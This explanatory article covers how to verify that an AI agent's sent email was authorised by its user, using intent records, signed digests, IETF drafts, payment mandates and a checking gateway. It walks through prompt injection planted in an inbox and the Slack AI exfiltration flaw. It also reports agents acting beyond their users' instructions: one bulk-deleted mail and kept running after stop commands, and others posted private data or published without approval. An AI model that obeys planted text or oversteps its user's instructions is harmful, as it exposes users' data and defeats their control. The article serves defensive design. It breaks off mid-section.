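# Verifying that an AI agent's email was authorised by its user

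## What it means for a user to have authorised an agent's email

Verifying email authorisation for an AI agent means establishing whether its user asked for a message it has sent or is about to send. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes a request in ordinary language, plans the steps and carries them out through other software. Many agents can now search their users' mailboxes, draft replies and, if the user allows it, send mail without anyone checking it first. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks* describes several ways this can go wrong with Anthropic's assistant. The model may invent facts in a message, misread a request and forward something the user never meant to share, or follow a command hidden in an incoming email.

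Ordinary mail systems offer little protection against any of these. A mail service receives the recipient's address, the message body and a credential, but not the conversation in which the user gave the instruction. A message the user wanted therefore looks the same when sent as one the agent came up with by itself.

### From the instruction to the sent message

In a hypothetical example, Maria tells her assistant, "Find Northwind's latest invoice and email it to our accountant, Omar." Her contacts list Omar as omar@ledger.example. The assistant will have a sub-agent, a second agent working under it, write the covering note. A stranger has planted text in one of the messages in Maria's inbox, asking that invoices also go to billing@northwind-pay.example.

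The model inside the assistant produces only text. It acts by producing a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to do something. The program that surrounds the model runs the call and feeds the result back as more text, and the model continues from there. In Maria's case, an early call searches the mailbox for Northwind and returns several messages, including the newest invoice and the one with the planted text. Another call looks up Omar's address. The sub-agent returns a short note. The model then produces a send_email call with Omar's address as the recipient, the note as the body and the invoice as the attachment.

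When Maria first connected the assistant, her mail provider asked her to sign in and approve a list of permissions, called scopes, such as "may read mail" or "may send mail". The provider then issued an access token for those scopes, a string that the assistant's software attaches to every request in place of her password. When the send_email request arrives, the mail service checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that its scopes include sending. If it passes, the service sends the email from Maria's address.

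If the model follows the planted text, it produces the same call with billing@northwind-pay.example added to the copy field. The software attaches the same token, and the mail service runs the same checks with the same result.

### Valid login, valid permission, unrequested email

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation, as most deployed systems use the term, establishes whether the caller may perform a given type of operation. An agent's email can pass both checks even if the user never asked for that email.

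| | Invoice to Omar | Invoice to Omar, copied to billing@northwind-pay.example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling? | Maria's assistant, with a valid token | Maria's assistant, with a valid token |
| Does the scope permit the call? | Yes | Yes |
| Did Maria ask for this email? | Yes | No |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how agents obtain and use permission, notes that a scope such as email.send doesn't specify the task, the recipient, any limits on content or who passed the authority along. Better credentials don't supply this information. Tying a token to a cryptographic key stops a thief from reusing it, but the assistant still holds the key when its model picks the wrong recipient. Proof that Maria signed in this morning doesn't show that she authorised a particular email. An extension to OAuth,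 the standard behind most access tokens, is a real improvement because it lets a request carry the details of a single transaction. But a person or program must still derive those details from Maria's instruction, and Surapani and colleagues identify this step as the unsolved part.

Saying that Maria authorised the email is therefore a stronger claim than saying that her token permitted it. The review counts delegation and consent as part of authorisation, so an agent with a valid token may still lack authority for a particular request. By that definition the copied email is an authorisation failure, but a mail provider would log it as an authorised call because it tested only the token and its scopes.

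An agent may act under its own account or its user's. Anthropic's *Security and data* describes both arrangements for Claude in the workplace chat service Slack. Requests made in a channel reach other systems through the agent's own service accounts, while requests made in direct messages use the user's account. A separate account shows outsiders that an agent acted, whereas a shared account shows them only the user's name, as Omar sees only Maria's. But even a separate account does not show whether anyone asked for the action, so Omar still could not tell whether Maria did.

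### The confused deputy and prompt injection

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that holds authority from one party and uses it for another. Norman Hardy described the original case in 1988. A commercial time-sharing service offered its customers a compiler, and each customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, because it collected usage statistics there, and the same directory held the service's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the debugging output file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

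The customer gave the compiler a file name with no permission attached, and the compiler used its own permission to write to the file, so nobody had to bypass an access control. Security researchers use the term ambient authority for permission that applies to any object a program names. A token with a send scope gives Maria's assistant ambient authority over her outgoing mail, since it lets the assistant send to any address. The classic remedy is to bundle the name of an object with the permission to use it, so that the customer can pass the compiler only files that the customer may write to.

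The stranger who planted text in Maria's inbox is in the same position as the customer. The stranger can send mail to Maria but can't send it as her, whereas her assistant can. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. It makes the assistant act as the stranger's deputy.

The compiler received the file name in a field meant for file names, but a language model takes in Maria's sentence, her inbox and the sub-agent's reply as one run of text. Its training, not a fixed rule, determines which parts it treats as commands. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness in models, because content from a tool is acted on with authority that belongs to the human user. They conclude that a model's output should be one input to the authorisation decision and never the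 decision itself. A model that is better at ignoring planted text makes fewer bad calls, but that doesn't give a developer a way to tell whether the call now waiting to run is one of them.

### What Maria said, what the assistant inferred, what she authorised

Whether Maria asked for an email depends on her instruction, which is what she told the agent through a channel that others cannot write to, here the assistant's input box. Others can write to her inbox, so a message there is not an instruction, even if it appears to come from Maria. Her expressed intent is the content of her instruction, not what she privately had in mind.

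Maria's sentence does not include Omar's address or mention a covering note, and "latest" could mean the invoice issued most recently or the one that arrived last. The assistant fills these gaps with inferred intent, which is its conclusions about what Maria wants beyond what she said. Authorised intent consists of her expressed intent and only those inferences she has accepted, either by confirming them or by agreeing beforehand to a rule, for example that a first name means the matching person in her contacts.

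A system can check an email only against what Maria expressed, in the instruction itself or in a later confirmation or rule, because it has no record of her private thoughts. If Maria said "invoice" while thinking of a credit note, she authorised an email carrying the invoice even though she did not want it. If the assistant sent Omar an overdue reminder along with the invoice, Maria might be delighted, but her later approval would not change the fact that the assistant had no authority to send the reminder at the time.

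Authorisation has to extend somewhat beyond the literal words of a request, because people delegate work so that they do not have to spell everything out. It covers inferences that complete the request, but not those that enlarge it. Maria's agent may look up Omar's address, for example, but may not add a second recipient. Some cases are less clear. Most people would expect a covering note even though Maria never mentioned one, but using that note to tell Omar to dispute the bill would go well beyond anything she said.

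Surapani and colleagues describe the same difficulty from the system's side. A user who writes "summarize and send the report" has stated a goal, but a machine would need what they call an authorization envelope, a structured object that limits the operations, objects, recipients, time window and delegation. Maria's sentence is fairly clear about the operations, object and recipient, but it does not specify how long the instruction holds or whether a sub-agent may take part. If the assistant holds the email until tomorrow and a newer Northwind invoice arrives overnight, her words do not settle which invoice she authorised it to send.

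### The graph of authority and the graph of information

An email has two histories. One covers the power to act. Maria gave a task to the assistant, the assistant gave part of it to the sub-agent, and the mail service carried out the final request. The other covers the content. The recipient's address came from Maria's contacts, the attachment from Northwind's message and the body from the sub-agent. Each history forms a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, and Surapani and colleagues argue that mixing up the two graphs obscures the analysis.

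The graph of authority has five layers: the human user, the operator that configures the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools or services that carry out the work. The operator can forbid what the user asks for, as when a company bars its staff from emailing invoices to outside addresses. In a well-designed system, authority shrinks or stays the same as it moves down the layers. The path can branch, since one agent may start several others, and the branches may merge again. The graph of information records where content came from (user instructions, retrieved documents, stored memory or tool outputs) and where it can flow, up to the point where it leaves the system.

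Maria's inbox is in the graph of authority as a resource that the assistant may read, and in the graph of information as a source of text, some of it written by people who want to harm her. Permission to read a message does not include permission to follow instructions in it, but a system that tracks only authority cannot represent this difference.

Two variants of the example show why a check must cover both the authority to act and the origin of the information used. In the version with the planted text, the authority is in order at every step, since Maria did delegate the task, the assistant may send mail, and the token is valid. The fault appears only in the graph of information, where the address in the copy field traces back to a stranger's message instead of to Maria's words or her contacts. In the other variant, the sub-agent is asked only to write the covering note but sends the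 email itself, with the right invoice, to the right address. Every value has a sound origin, but the sub-agent was never given authority to send.

A check that tracks where content came from can still allow outside material. The invoice came from outside, and Maria wants it sent. Northwind's message may supply the attachment but may not determine who receives it. A workable check has to establish how each piece of content affected the email, as well as where it came from.

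Records of either history count as evidence only if nobody can alter them unnoticed, and digests and digital signatures are the standard cryptographic tools for this. A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from data. The widely used hash function SHA-256 returns 256 bits whether the input is one line or a whole mailbox. The same input always gives the same digest, changing one letter in Omar's address gives a completely different one, and finding two inputs with the same digest should be infeasible. A digest alone does not protect against someone who can replace both the data and the digest, but a digital signature does. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes a digest of the record and uses the private key to sign it, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly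 that record. The signature does not show whether the signer read or understood the record. If the assistant's software can use Maria's key without her involvement, a signature made with that key is evidence about the software and not about Maria. Mail domains also sign outgoing messages, but those signatures identify the domain and contain no information about Maria's instruction.

### Documented failures and their causes

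Agents with valid logins and adequate permissions have taken actions that their users never asked for. These actions had different causes, which need different remedies.

A flaw that the security firm PromptArmor found and demonstrated in Slack AI, an assistant inside Slack, shows how hijacking works. Slack AI drew its answers from private channels the user could read and from public channels, including ones the user had never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* explains that an instruction in a retrieved message was likely to take effect in place of the user's query or in addition to it. An attacker could therefore reach private data they had no access to by posting in a public channel. OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) records the case in a monitor of AI incidents and notes that Slack patched the flaw. Salesforce,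 Slack's owner, said in TechRadar's *Slack AI could be tricked into leaking login details and more* that an attacker would have needed an account in the same workspace, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. In email, an instruction that takes effect in addition to the user's request can be hard to notice. Maria's planted text requires only a copy, so Omar still receives his invoice and nothing seems to be missing.

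In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's own machine. It began deleting messages in bulk, with no attacker involved. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots, in which she told the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, as Krebs on Security (2026) also recounts.

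Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a long conversation to make room, and that her original instruction was lost as a result. The same routine had worked well on a small test inbox. In 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*, she calls the episode a "rookie mistake". The diagnosis is her own, but it fits the sequence of events, and the same thing could happen to outgoing mail. If Maria had added "show me before you send" and that restriction was held only in the model's working text, it could vanish halfway through the task while the token still permitted sending. Defences against planted text would not help her, because the problem would be the loss of her own instruction.

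In October 2026, Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, leaked the technology founder Shane Mac's bank balances and a detailed breakdown of his spending to his company's executive channel on Slack. Mac had connected his bank account to the Bot. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mac's posts, including his remark that the message went out "As me". *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that the exposure came after agents had shared one cloud computer. According to xAI's documentation, *Work with Grok Bot*, all the Bots on an account share files, command-line credentials and signed-in browser sessions, and their screens are "separate work surfaces, not separate security boundaries". A Bot that is signed in to Slack can therefore reach bank data that another Bot has saved. The Bot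 told Mac "That's on me", but a model's apology is generated text and poor evidence of what went wrong.

An incident at Meta in March 2026 also involved the wrong audience. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question from a company forum, and the agent posted its answer to the forum without approval. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, quoting The Verge, adds that the answer was meant only for the engineer. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours staff without clearance could reach sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta said that nobody had misused user data. The agent had permission to write an answer for one reader but published it to many, much as an agent asked to draft a reply to Omar might send it to him.

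Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports a user's unconfirmed claim that ChatGPT used their Gmail account to write to the FBI without permission. Even a genuine message in the account's sent folder would not show whether the user had authorised it, because it would look the same if the user had asked for it, the agent had misread a request or a hidden instruction had triggered it. Telling these apart requires a record of what the user told the agent, made before the email existed and kept where the agent could not rewrite it.

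## Recording the user's instruction at the start

The assistant's software has to create a protected record of what Maria asked for, called the intent record, before it passes her sentence to the model. Once the model has read her inbox, its account of her request may include the stranger's planted text.

No finished standard covers recording a user's instruction to an agent. Engineers at several companies have posted draft OAuth extensions for doing so, and Google and Mastercard have published designs for signed records of purchases made by agents. These designs use much the same cryptography but differ in whose words go into the record and who signs it.

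### Capturing the instruction

1. Accept the instruction only through the user's own channel, here the assistant's input box once Maria has signed in. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Admission Assertions for Agentic Systems*, require the proof of identity to cover the request or its digest, because otherwise an attacker could pair Maria's valid login with a different request.
2. Fix the exact text. The software keeps the bytes it received and corrects nothing. In the usual UTF-8 encoding, the apostrophe in "Northwind's" takes one byte if it is straight and three if a phone keyboard has curled it, so a program that tidies punctuation will change the digest.
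3. Compute a digest. Two programs can write the same structured data with its fields in a different order and get different digests. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, avoids this by putting the data into a fixed form first. The hashed data also include a type label and the issuer's address, so that nobody can pass off the digest of one kind of object as that of another.
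4. Bind the digest to the user, the agent, the session and an expiry time. Without the agent's identity, another program could present the record as its own authority. Without an expiry time, the record could still justify an email next year.
5. Sign all of these fields together, so that nobody can attach Maria's digest to a later expiry time or a different agent.
6. Store the record where the agent cannot write. A signature exposes an edited record but not a deleted one, so the store should accept additions and refuse deletions.

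### Maria's intent record

If Maria gives her instruction on the morning of 4 December 2026, the record could look like this.

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A random 128-bit value | Lets later records and send requests refer to this instruction |
| Text | "Find Northwind's latest invoice and email it to our accountant, Omar." | Preserves her exact words |
| Random value | A second random number, kept with the text | Stops outsiders from recovering the sentence by hashing guesses |
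| Digest | SHA-256 of the text and the random value | Lets other systems refer to the sentence without seeing it |
| User | Maria's account number and the identity provider that issued it | Distinguishes her from any other Maria |
| Agent | The assistant's identifier and a fingerprint of its public key | Stops another program from using the record |
| Channel and session | The assistant's input box, in her signed-in session | Shows how the text arrived |
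| Received | 09:14:05 UTC | Places the instruction before the email |
| Expires | 10:14:05 UTC | Limits how long the instruction holds |
| Refers to | Nothing earlier | Links any conversation that the words depend on |
| Replaces | No earlier record | Links a correction to what it corrects |
| Signature | The signer's name and signature over every field above | Exposes alterations |

The record of Maria's instruction omits Omar's address because the assistant has to infer it. That inference belongs in a separate record, along with the limits that a program derives from Maria's words. If the invoice goes to the wrong Omar, an auditor can use the two records to tell whether the fault lay in Maria's instruction or in the lookup. McGuinness similarly computes one digest for the task and another for the permissions derived from it.

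Maria did not set an expiry time either, so the application used its default of one hour, and it should tell her so. A short default reduces the chance that a newer Northwind invoice arrives while the instruction is still in force.

The record also has a current state (active, replaced, cancelled or expired), which has to stay outside the signed fields because it changes. McGuinness's design likewise allows only the state to change once the record exists.

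### Who signs the record

Three parties could plausibly hold the key that signs the record.

| Signer | What the signature proves | Who could forge it |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's device | A key on her device signed this text, after any unlocking that the device requires | Malware, or an agent on the device that can use the key |
| The application's server | The server recorded this text as coming from Maria's session | The company, an insider or an intruder, for any of its users |
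| The authorisation server | The server recorded that Maria confirmed the text on its consent page | The server's operator, or an intruder who obtains its key |

A device signature is the hardest for a distant company to fake, but not for an agent that runs on the same machine with Maria's permissions. The software that shows her the text could also display one sentence and sign another. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this problem for purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a "trusted surface" to display the request and obtain consent. This surface must run deterministic code and may not pass any of its processing to a language model.

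The application's server receives exactly what Maria typed, so it can record her words accurately. Its signature protects the record from tampering by outsiders, and by the model if the agent has no access to the signing key. However, the same company usually runs both the server and the agent. If Maria and the company disagree about what she asked for, the record won't settle the dispute, because the company could have written it itself.

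An authorisation server issues access tokens and is often run by the mail provider or an employer. In *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that this server show the user a description of the operation, then sign a record of the displayed text and of how and when the user confirmed it. They acknowledge that the record proves only that the server recorded a confirmation, since a compromised server could fabricate one. Where stronger proof is needed, they recommend adding user-side signatures or independent audits. One of their suggested values for the user's action is "implicit_consent", so a program that checks the signature without reading this field could accept implied consent as if the user had clicked to confirm.

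The authorisation server also receives the agent's version of the request, which may differ from the user's. In an example from *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), a user asks for "something cheap" on the night of 11 November, and the consent page offers to add items under $50 to the cart. The agent's proposal to the server leaves out the user's words, though the agent may attach a digest of them. One of the draft's stated purposes is to record what the user originally said, but a digest can't do that unless somebody has also kept the text. The agent supplies the digest, so a hijacked one could compute it from a sentence the user never wrote.

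The March 2026 version of Liu and colleagues' evidence draft included notes on how an instruction had been interpreted, such as "cheap" becoming a $50 limit. The June version dropped these notes and kept only a rating of the amount of interpretation as none, low, medium or high. Taking Omar's address from Maria's contacts would probably rate as "low", since the draft gives that rating to filling in a saved shipping address. An auditor would learn that the assistant had interpreted the instruction, but not which Omar it chose.

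When Maria's instruction to send the email arrives, the application's server can sign a digest of her exact words, and her device can countersign the same digest. Two signatures are better than one because a forger would need both keys.

### The Intent Admission Assertion

A related problem is that the system that carries out a request is often several steps away from the place where the user made it. *Who Approved This Request?*, a set of slides by Jiang, Li and colleagues at Huawei for a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains OAuth, illustrates this with a refund. A user asks an agent to refund order 123, up to $50. A malicious agent changes this to at least $5,000 on order 125 and presents a valid token with the scope payments:write. The executor, the system that makes the payment, checks the caller's identity, the scope and the key tied to the token,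 but it never receives the request that the user approved. All three checks pass, so it refunds $5,000.

The draft puts an admission point where requests enter the system. The admission point authenticates the originator (whoever produced the request) and checks a policy on what that originator may request. The policy can depend on whether the originator is running in the foreground, unattended or on a schedule. If the policy requires consent, the admission point obtains it from the user or the resource owner. If it admits the request, it then signs an Intent Admission Assertion; otherwise it issues none. The agent carries the assertion to the executor but never signs it.

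Five bindings make the assertion useless outside its original setting:

- A digest called intent_ref ties it to the request as admitted.
- The admitted action and resource state what the executor may do, and the assertion can add limits on things such as amount or destination.
- A field called cnf identifies the key of the party allowed to present the assertion, so a thief with a copy cannot use it.
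- A field called aud names the executor that may accept it.
- An expiry time and a single-use identifier prevent reuse. The assertion in the draft's example lasts two minutes.

Before acting, the executor verifies the signature, the expiry time and the presenter's key, and checks that the aud field contains its own name and that the identifier is new. It then recomputes the digest from the request it received and compares the result with intent_ref. It also compares the operation it is about to perform with the admitted action and limits. Jiang and colleagues require the executor to refuse if any check fails. It must also refuse if it can't interpret or enforce a limit, unless local policy explicitly lets it ignore that limit.

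In the refund case, if the agent submits the altered request for order 125, the recomputed digest does not match the recorded one. If it submits the user's original request but asks the executor to pay $5,000, the digest matches, and the fraud is detectable only because the payment exceeds the $50 limit.

An ordinary mail service would not read such an assertion, so the executor for Maria's email would have to be a gateway, a program outside the agent's control that holds the mail credentials and checks every send request. The position of the admission point matters even more, because the draft allows an agent to be the originator. An admission point placed after Maria's assistant could correctly certify a request that the assistant had composed from the planted text, and if the policy did not require consent for email, nobody would ask Maria to approve it. An admission point at her input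 box would instead hash her own sentence. It would also attract attackers, because an intruder who controls it can issue assertions on behalf of any originator. The draft's safeguards are to protect the admission point's keys and restrict which originators each issuer may vouch for.

### Missions

A single-use assertion suits one payment or one email better than a task that runs through many searches, drafts and messages. McGuinness treats the whole task as an object, called a mission, that lasts longer than individual tokens. The agent submits a goal, the systems it needs and an expiry time. The authorisation server works out the permissions the task requires and shows them to the user, who approves them as well as the goal. McGuinness requires this approval because nothing guarantees that the derived permissions reflect the goal the user read.

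The server then stores the mission, and every token issued under it carries the mission's identifier and the digest of the approved permissions. The server issues new tokens only while the mission is active. In the draft's mail example, an agent may send messages only to recipients in one domain. If the mission for Maria's request allowed only ledger.example, it would block the copy to northwind-pay.example but allow a message to anyone at Omar's firm. McGuinness leaves checking individual actions to a separate layer and says the mission alone is enough only for low-risk work.

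A component called a mission shaper, which may be a language model, turns the user's words into the goal. *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), an earlier version of the proposal, tells the shaper to raise ambiguities rather than guess, and treats its output as a proposal without authority. The stored goal is still in the shaper's words, and none of these OAuth drafts requires anyone to keep the sentence Maria typed, so a developer who adopts one would still need the intent record. *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a parallel system outside OAuth in which an agent describes what it intends to do and a "Mission Authority" approves it.

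### Signed mandates for payments

AP2 calls its signed records mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for that basket. If the user is present, the merchant signs the final checkout, the trusted surface displays it, and the user approves a closed mandate containing the checkout's digest. If the user is absent, they approve an open mandate beforehand, which contains the agent's public key and constraints such as a budget or permitted payment methods. The agent later signs a closed mandate with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check the purchase against the constraints.

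Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has the same two modes, called immediate and autonomous. In immediate mode the user confirms the final values, for instance three tennis balls for $5.99, and the agent only forwards them. In autonomous mode the user might allow up to $300 for a racket and balls from one shop. The agent then chooses the goods and records its choice in a third signed layer. The layer signed by the user lasts about 15 minutes in immediate mode and between 24 hours and 30 days in autonomous mode, according to a summary by Legal Context Protocol.

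Verifiable Intent and AP2 differ in how they establish who the user is. Verifiable Intent starts from an issuer-signed credential that ties the consumer's identity to a payment instrument. AP2 accepts either a user's credential or a signature from an agent provider on a trusted list. If the provider signs, the user depends on it much as Maria would depend on her assistant's company. Mastercard promises "clear proof of authorization", but in autonomous mode the user's signature proves that they accepted the limits, not that they would have chosen that racket.

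A user can specify an amount and a payee in advance more easily than the content of an email. A program can compare $280 with $300, and a merchant has a stable identifier. The merchant also supplies a signed description of the goods before the sale, but Omar sends Maria no such description of the email he expects. When Maria gives the instruction, her covering note hasn't been written, and thousands of different notes would satisfy the instruction. Limiting the agent to one email also doesn't cap the damage in the way a spending limit caps the loss from a bad purchase, since a single sentence can disclose a secret or concede a dispute.

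Some parts of an email resemble a payment. The software can lock in Omar's address once it has looked it up, and the invoice's digest once the assistant has found the invoice. For the body, however, the closest equivalent to a closed mandate is Maria's approval of the finished message.

AP2 has two other lessons for email. It guards against anyone working out a basket's contents by hashing likely baskets. A one-sentence instruction is just as easy to guess, so its hash needs the same protection. AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one, which is meant to stop one permission from paying for several purchases. But the rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 itself treats the agent as a potential attacker, so for email the gateway should count how often each permission is used.

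### Instructions that change, continue or depend on context

Suppose Maria writes, while the assistant is still searching, "Actually, send it to Priya instead." The software should create a second record that names the first in its "replaces" field, and mark the first as replaced. It should leave the original wording unedited, because that wording authorised any email sent before the correction. In McGuinness's scheme, a new recipient would need a new approval, since permissions may shrink during a mission but never grow. A correction such as "Leave out the covering note" only narrows the task, so it could take effect at once. Both kinds of correction must come through Maria's input box.

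A cancellation has to change the record's state without the model's cooperation. Summer Yue's requests to stop went to the same model that was deleting her mail, and it carried on. McGuinness requires that users be able to revoke a mission without holding any token. Revocation blocks new tokens immediately, but existing ones work until they expire. In the draft's example that could take five minutes, long enough for an assistant to send a great deal of mail. The authorisation server can offer an optional live status check, and a gateway that checks the record's state before every send would close the gap, though it could not recall emails already sent.

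A standing instruction such as "answer routine customer mail" authorises messages that Maria cannot foresee. McGuinness advises against broad standing missions and prefers a separate approval for each task. For open-ended work, the draft suggests limits that apply throughout, such as a single customer, a maximum amount or a fixed period. Maria's record could name the support mailbox, restrict replies to the person who wrote in and expire after 30 days. Whether a given message is "routine" would still be a matter of judgment. The software should also log the incoming message that prompted each reply. That message supplies much of the reply's content, but the customer who wrote it has no authority over what the assistant does.

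A standing instruction can also weaken the limits on other tasks. If Maria's invoice request and her customer-mail rule are both active, a gateway that accepts any matching record might approve an email to billing@northwind-pay.example as a reply to a customer. Each send request should cite one record, and the gateway should check the email against only that record.

Some instructions make sense only with the conversation before them. If the assistant asks, "Shall I copy Northwind's billing address too?" and Maria answers "Yes", her answer authorises nothing by itself. The record has to include the question as she saw it, labelled as the assistant's words, and the earlier messages that identify the invoice. An auditor needs the displayed text described in Liu and colleagues' evidence draft in this case, because Maria agreed to a sentence she did not write. The label matters because the assistant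 may have got the idea from the planted text. For a vague request such as "send it to him as well", the software can show Maria a complete sentence and ask her to confirm it, so that the record contains an instruction that makes sense without the conversation.

A restriction can also disappear while the agent works, as Yue says hers did during compaction. If Maria says "show me before you send", the software should save her words in the intent record and restore them to the model's working text after each compaction. This helps the model comply but doesn't force it to. Likewise, McGuinness's earlier profile turns "ask me before sending it" into the constraint "require user approval before sending", but the basic design doesn't require a machine to enforce it. A developer has to connect the constraint to a check at the gateway. If Maria states the restriction separately, for instance "never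 email anyone outside the company without asking me", the software should keep it in its own record and apply it to every later instruction until she withdraws it.

### Status in December 2026

The OAuth proposals are all Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless a newer version replaces them. They are individual submissions, and the IETF has not adopted them as standards. For instance, the status page for the evidence draft lists no publication stream. Among related drafts, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines consent evidence with policy and delegation, and *Policy, Lifecycle, and Intent Extensions for OAuth Rich Authorization Requests* (Chen and Su, 2026) adds the user's intent to OAuth requests. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) describes the wider system to which AAuth Mission was an optional addition.

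| Draft | Version | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Intent Admission Assertions | June 2026 | 25 December 2026 |
| Authorization Evidence | June 2026 | 25 December 2026 |
| Agent Operation Authorization | March 2026 | Expired 17 September 2026 |
| Mission-Bound Authorization | July 2026 | 7 January 2027 |
| AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework | July 2026 | 7 January 2027 |
| OAuth extensions by Chen and Su | April 2026 | Expired 24 October 2026 |
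| AAuth Mission | April 2026 | Expired 4 October 2026 |
| AAuth Protocol | August 2026 | 7 February 2027 |

The number of proposals is an obstacle. At a meeting of the OAuth working group on 1 June 2026, George Fletcher reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, more than he could process even with an AI model's help. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) also record a complaint that people were offering solutions before agreeing on the problem. The chair gave priority to the group's existing documents and asked for evidence that people would implement the new ones.

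Google's AP2, which is at version 0.2, and Verifiable Intent are payment formats and don't cover email. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reports that both moved in May 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys.

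## Turning the instruction into limits a program can check

The intent record preserves Maria's sentence, but a gateway can't check a send_email call against a sentence. The assistant's software therefore has to turn the instruction into limits, which are bounds that a program can check, such as a permitted recipient address or a maximum number of emails. If a limit is wrong, the gateway can let the wrong email through even when it enforces that limit correctly.

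### Maria's limits, step by step

As with the intent record, the software should set as many limits as it can before the assistant reads Maria's inbox and the text planted there.

1. List the actions. "Find" requires searching and reading mail, "email" requires sending, and "Omar" requires looking up a contact. Nothing in the sentence requires deleting messages or creating forwarding rules.
2. Resolve the recipient. Maria's contacts contain one accountant called Omar, so the software permits his address and requires the copy fields to be empty.
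3. Describe the attachment. The software doesn't yet know which file Maria means, so it writes a condition: one file, the most recently issued invoice from an address that her contacts list for Northwind. When the assistant finds that file, the software replaces the condition with the file's digest.
4. Count the messages. "Email it" describes one email.
5. Copy the expiry time from the intent record.
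6. Forbid everything else, so that the limits also cover actions nobody thought to list.

| Limit | Value | Stated, inferred or open |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Search and read mail, look up a contact, send email | Maria stated finding and emailing; the software inferred the lookup |
| Recipient | omar@ledger.example, with nobody copied | Maria stated the person; the software inferred the address and the empty copy fields |
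| Attachment | Northwind's latest invoice and no other file | Maria stated the invoice; the software inferred that "latest" means issued last; the exact file is open until the assistant finds it |
| Number of messages | One | Inferred from "email it" |
| Expiry | 10:14:05 UTC | Inferred from the application's one-hour default |
| Covering note | Plain text, no links, at most 100 words | Open, apart from the application's default caps |
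| Forbidden | All other actions, recipients and files | Inferred as a default |

Once the assistant has found the invoice, the rule for sending looks roughly like this:

```
allow send_email only if
    to = [omar@ledger.example]
    and cc = [] and bcc = []
    and attachment digests = [digest of the invoice]
    and emails already sent under this instruction = 0
    and current time < 10:14:05 UTC
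```

An email copied to billing@northwind-pay.example fails this rule because its copy field isn't empty. The gateway doesn't need to detect the planted text or work out why the model added the address.

The covering note is harder for a program to check. The program can cap the note's length and ban links, but it can't use those rules to detect whether the note contains a request for Omar to dispute the bill. A model judge or Maria herself has to check that.

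### The intent certificate

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a full design for a gateway that enforces such limits. For each request, the gateway issues an intent certificate, which combines a record of the request with the limits derived from it. Rules, a model or both may propose the limits, but only from the user's authenticated message and trusted details about it. Attachments, retrieved text, tool output, stored memory and the assistant's earlier replies can't contribute.

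A certificate for Maria's request could contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier and request hash | A reference number and a digest of her sentence |
| Subject binding | Maria, the assistant, its key, her organisation and workspace, the session and the message |
| Version binding | The versions of the text-formatting rules, the static policy and the tool list |
| Intent classes | Allowed: read, delegate. Denied: update, delete, admin |
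| Resource bounds | Northwind's messages, Omar's contact entry, one invoice |
| Effect bounds | One email to omar@ledger.example |
| Confidence | A score from 0 to 1 for the interpretation |
| Review mode | The most permissive outcome allowed, here "confirm" |
| Lifecycle | Times of issue, expiry and any revocation |
| Classifier source | Whether rules, a model or a person produced the interpretation |
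| Audit digest | A hash that links the certificate to log entries |

The "delegate" class covers sending on someone's behalf, but the "export" class also covers sending, along with downloads and bulk output. If the tool list puts send_email in both classes, the certificate has to allow both. Each class requires review, so this gateway would not send Maria's email until somebody approved it.

The gateway first uses the certificate to hide tools that the current request doesn't need. It starts with the tools that static policy permits, under the standing rules and scopes that apply to every request. Maria's assistant would see tools for searching, reading, looking up contacts and sending, but none for deleting mail. Hiding tools can't prevent a misdirected email, because send_email has to stay on the list. In a pilot with 54 attack tasks, three models proposed unsafe calls in 50% to 93% of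 tasks when they saw every tool, and in 44% to 70% when they saw the shorter list.

The gateway therefore also checks each proposed call. In symbols, C is the certificate, t the tool, x the arguments and ê an estimate of the call's effect:

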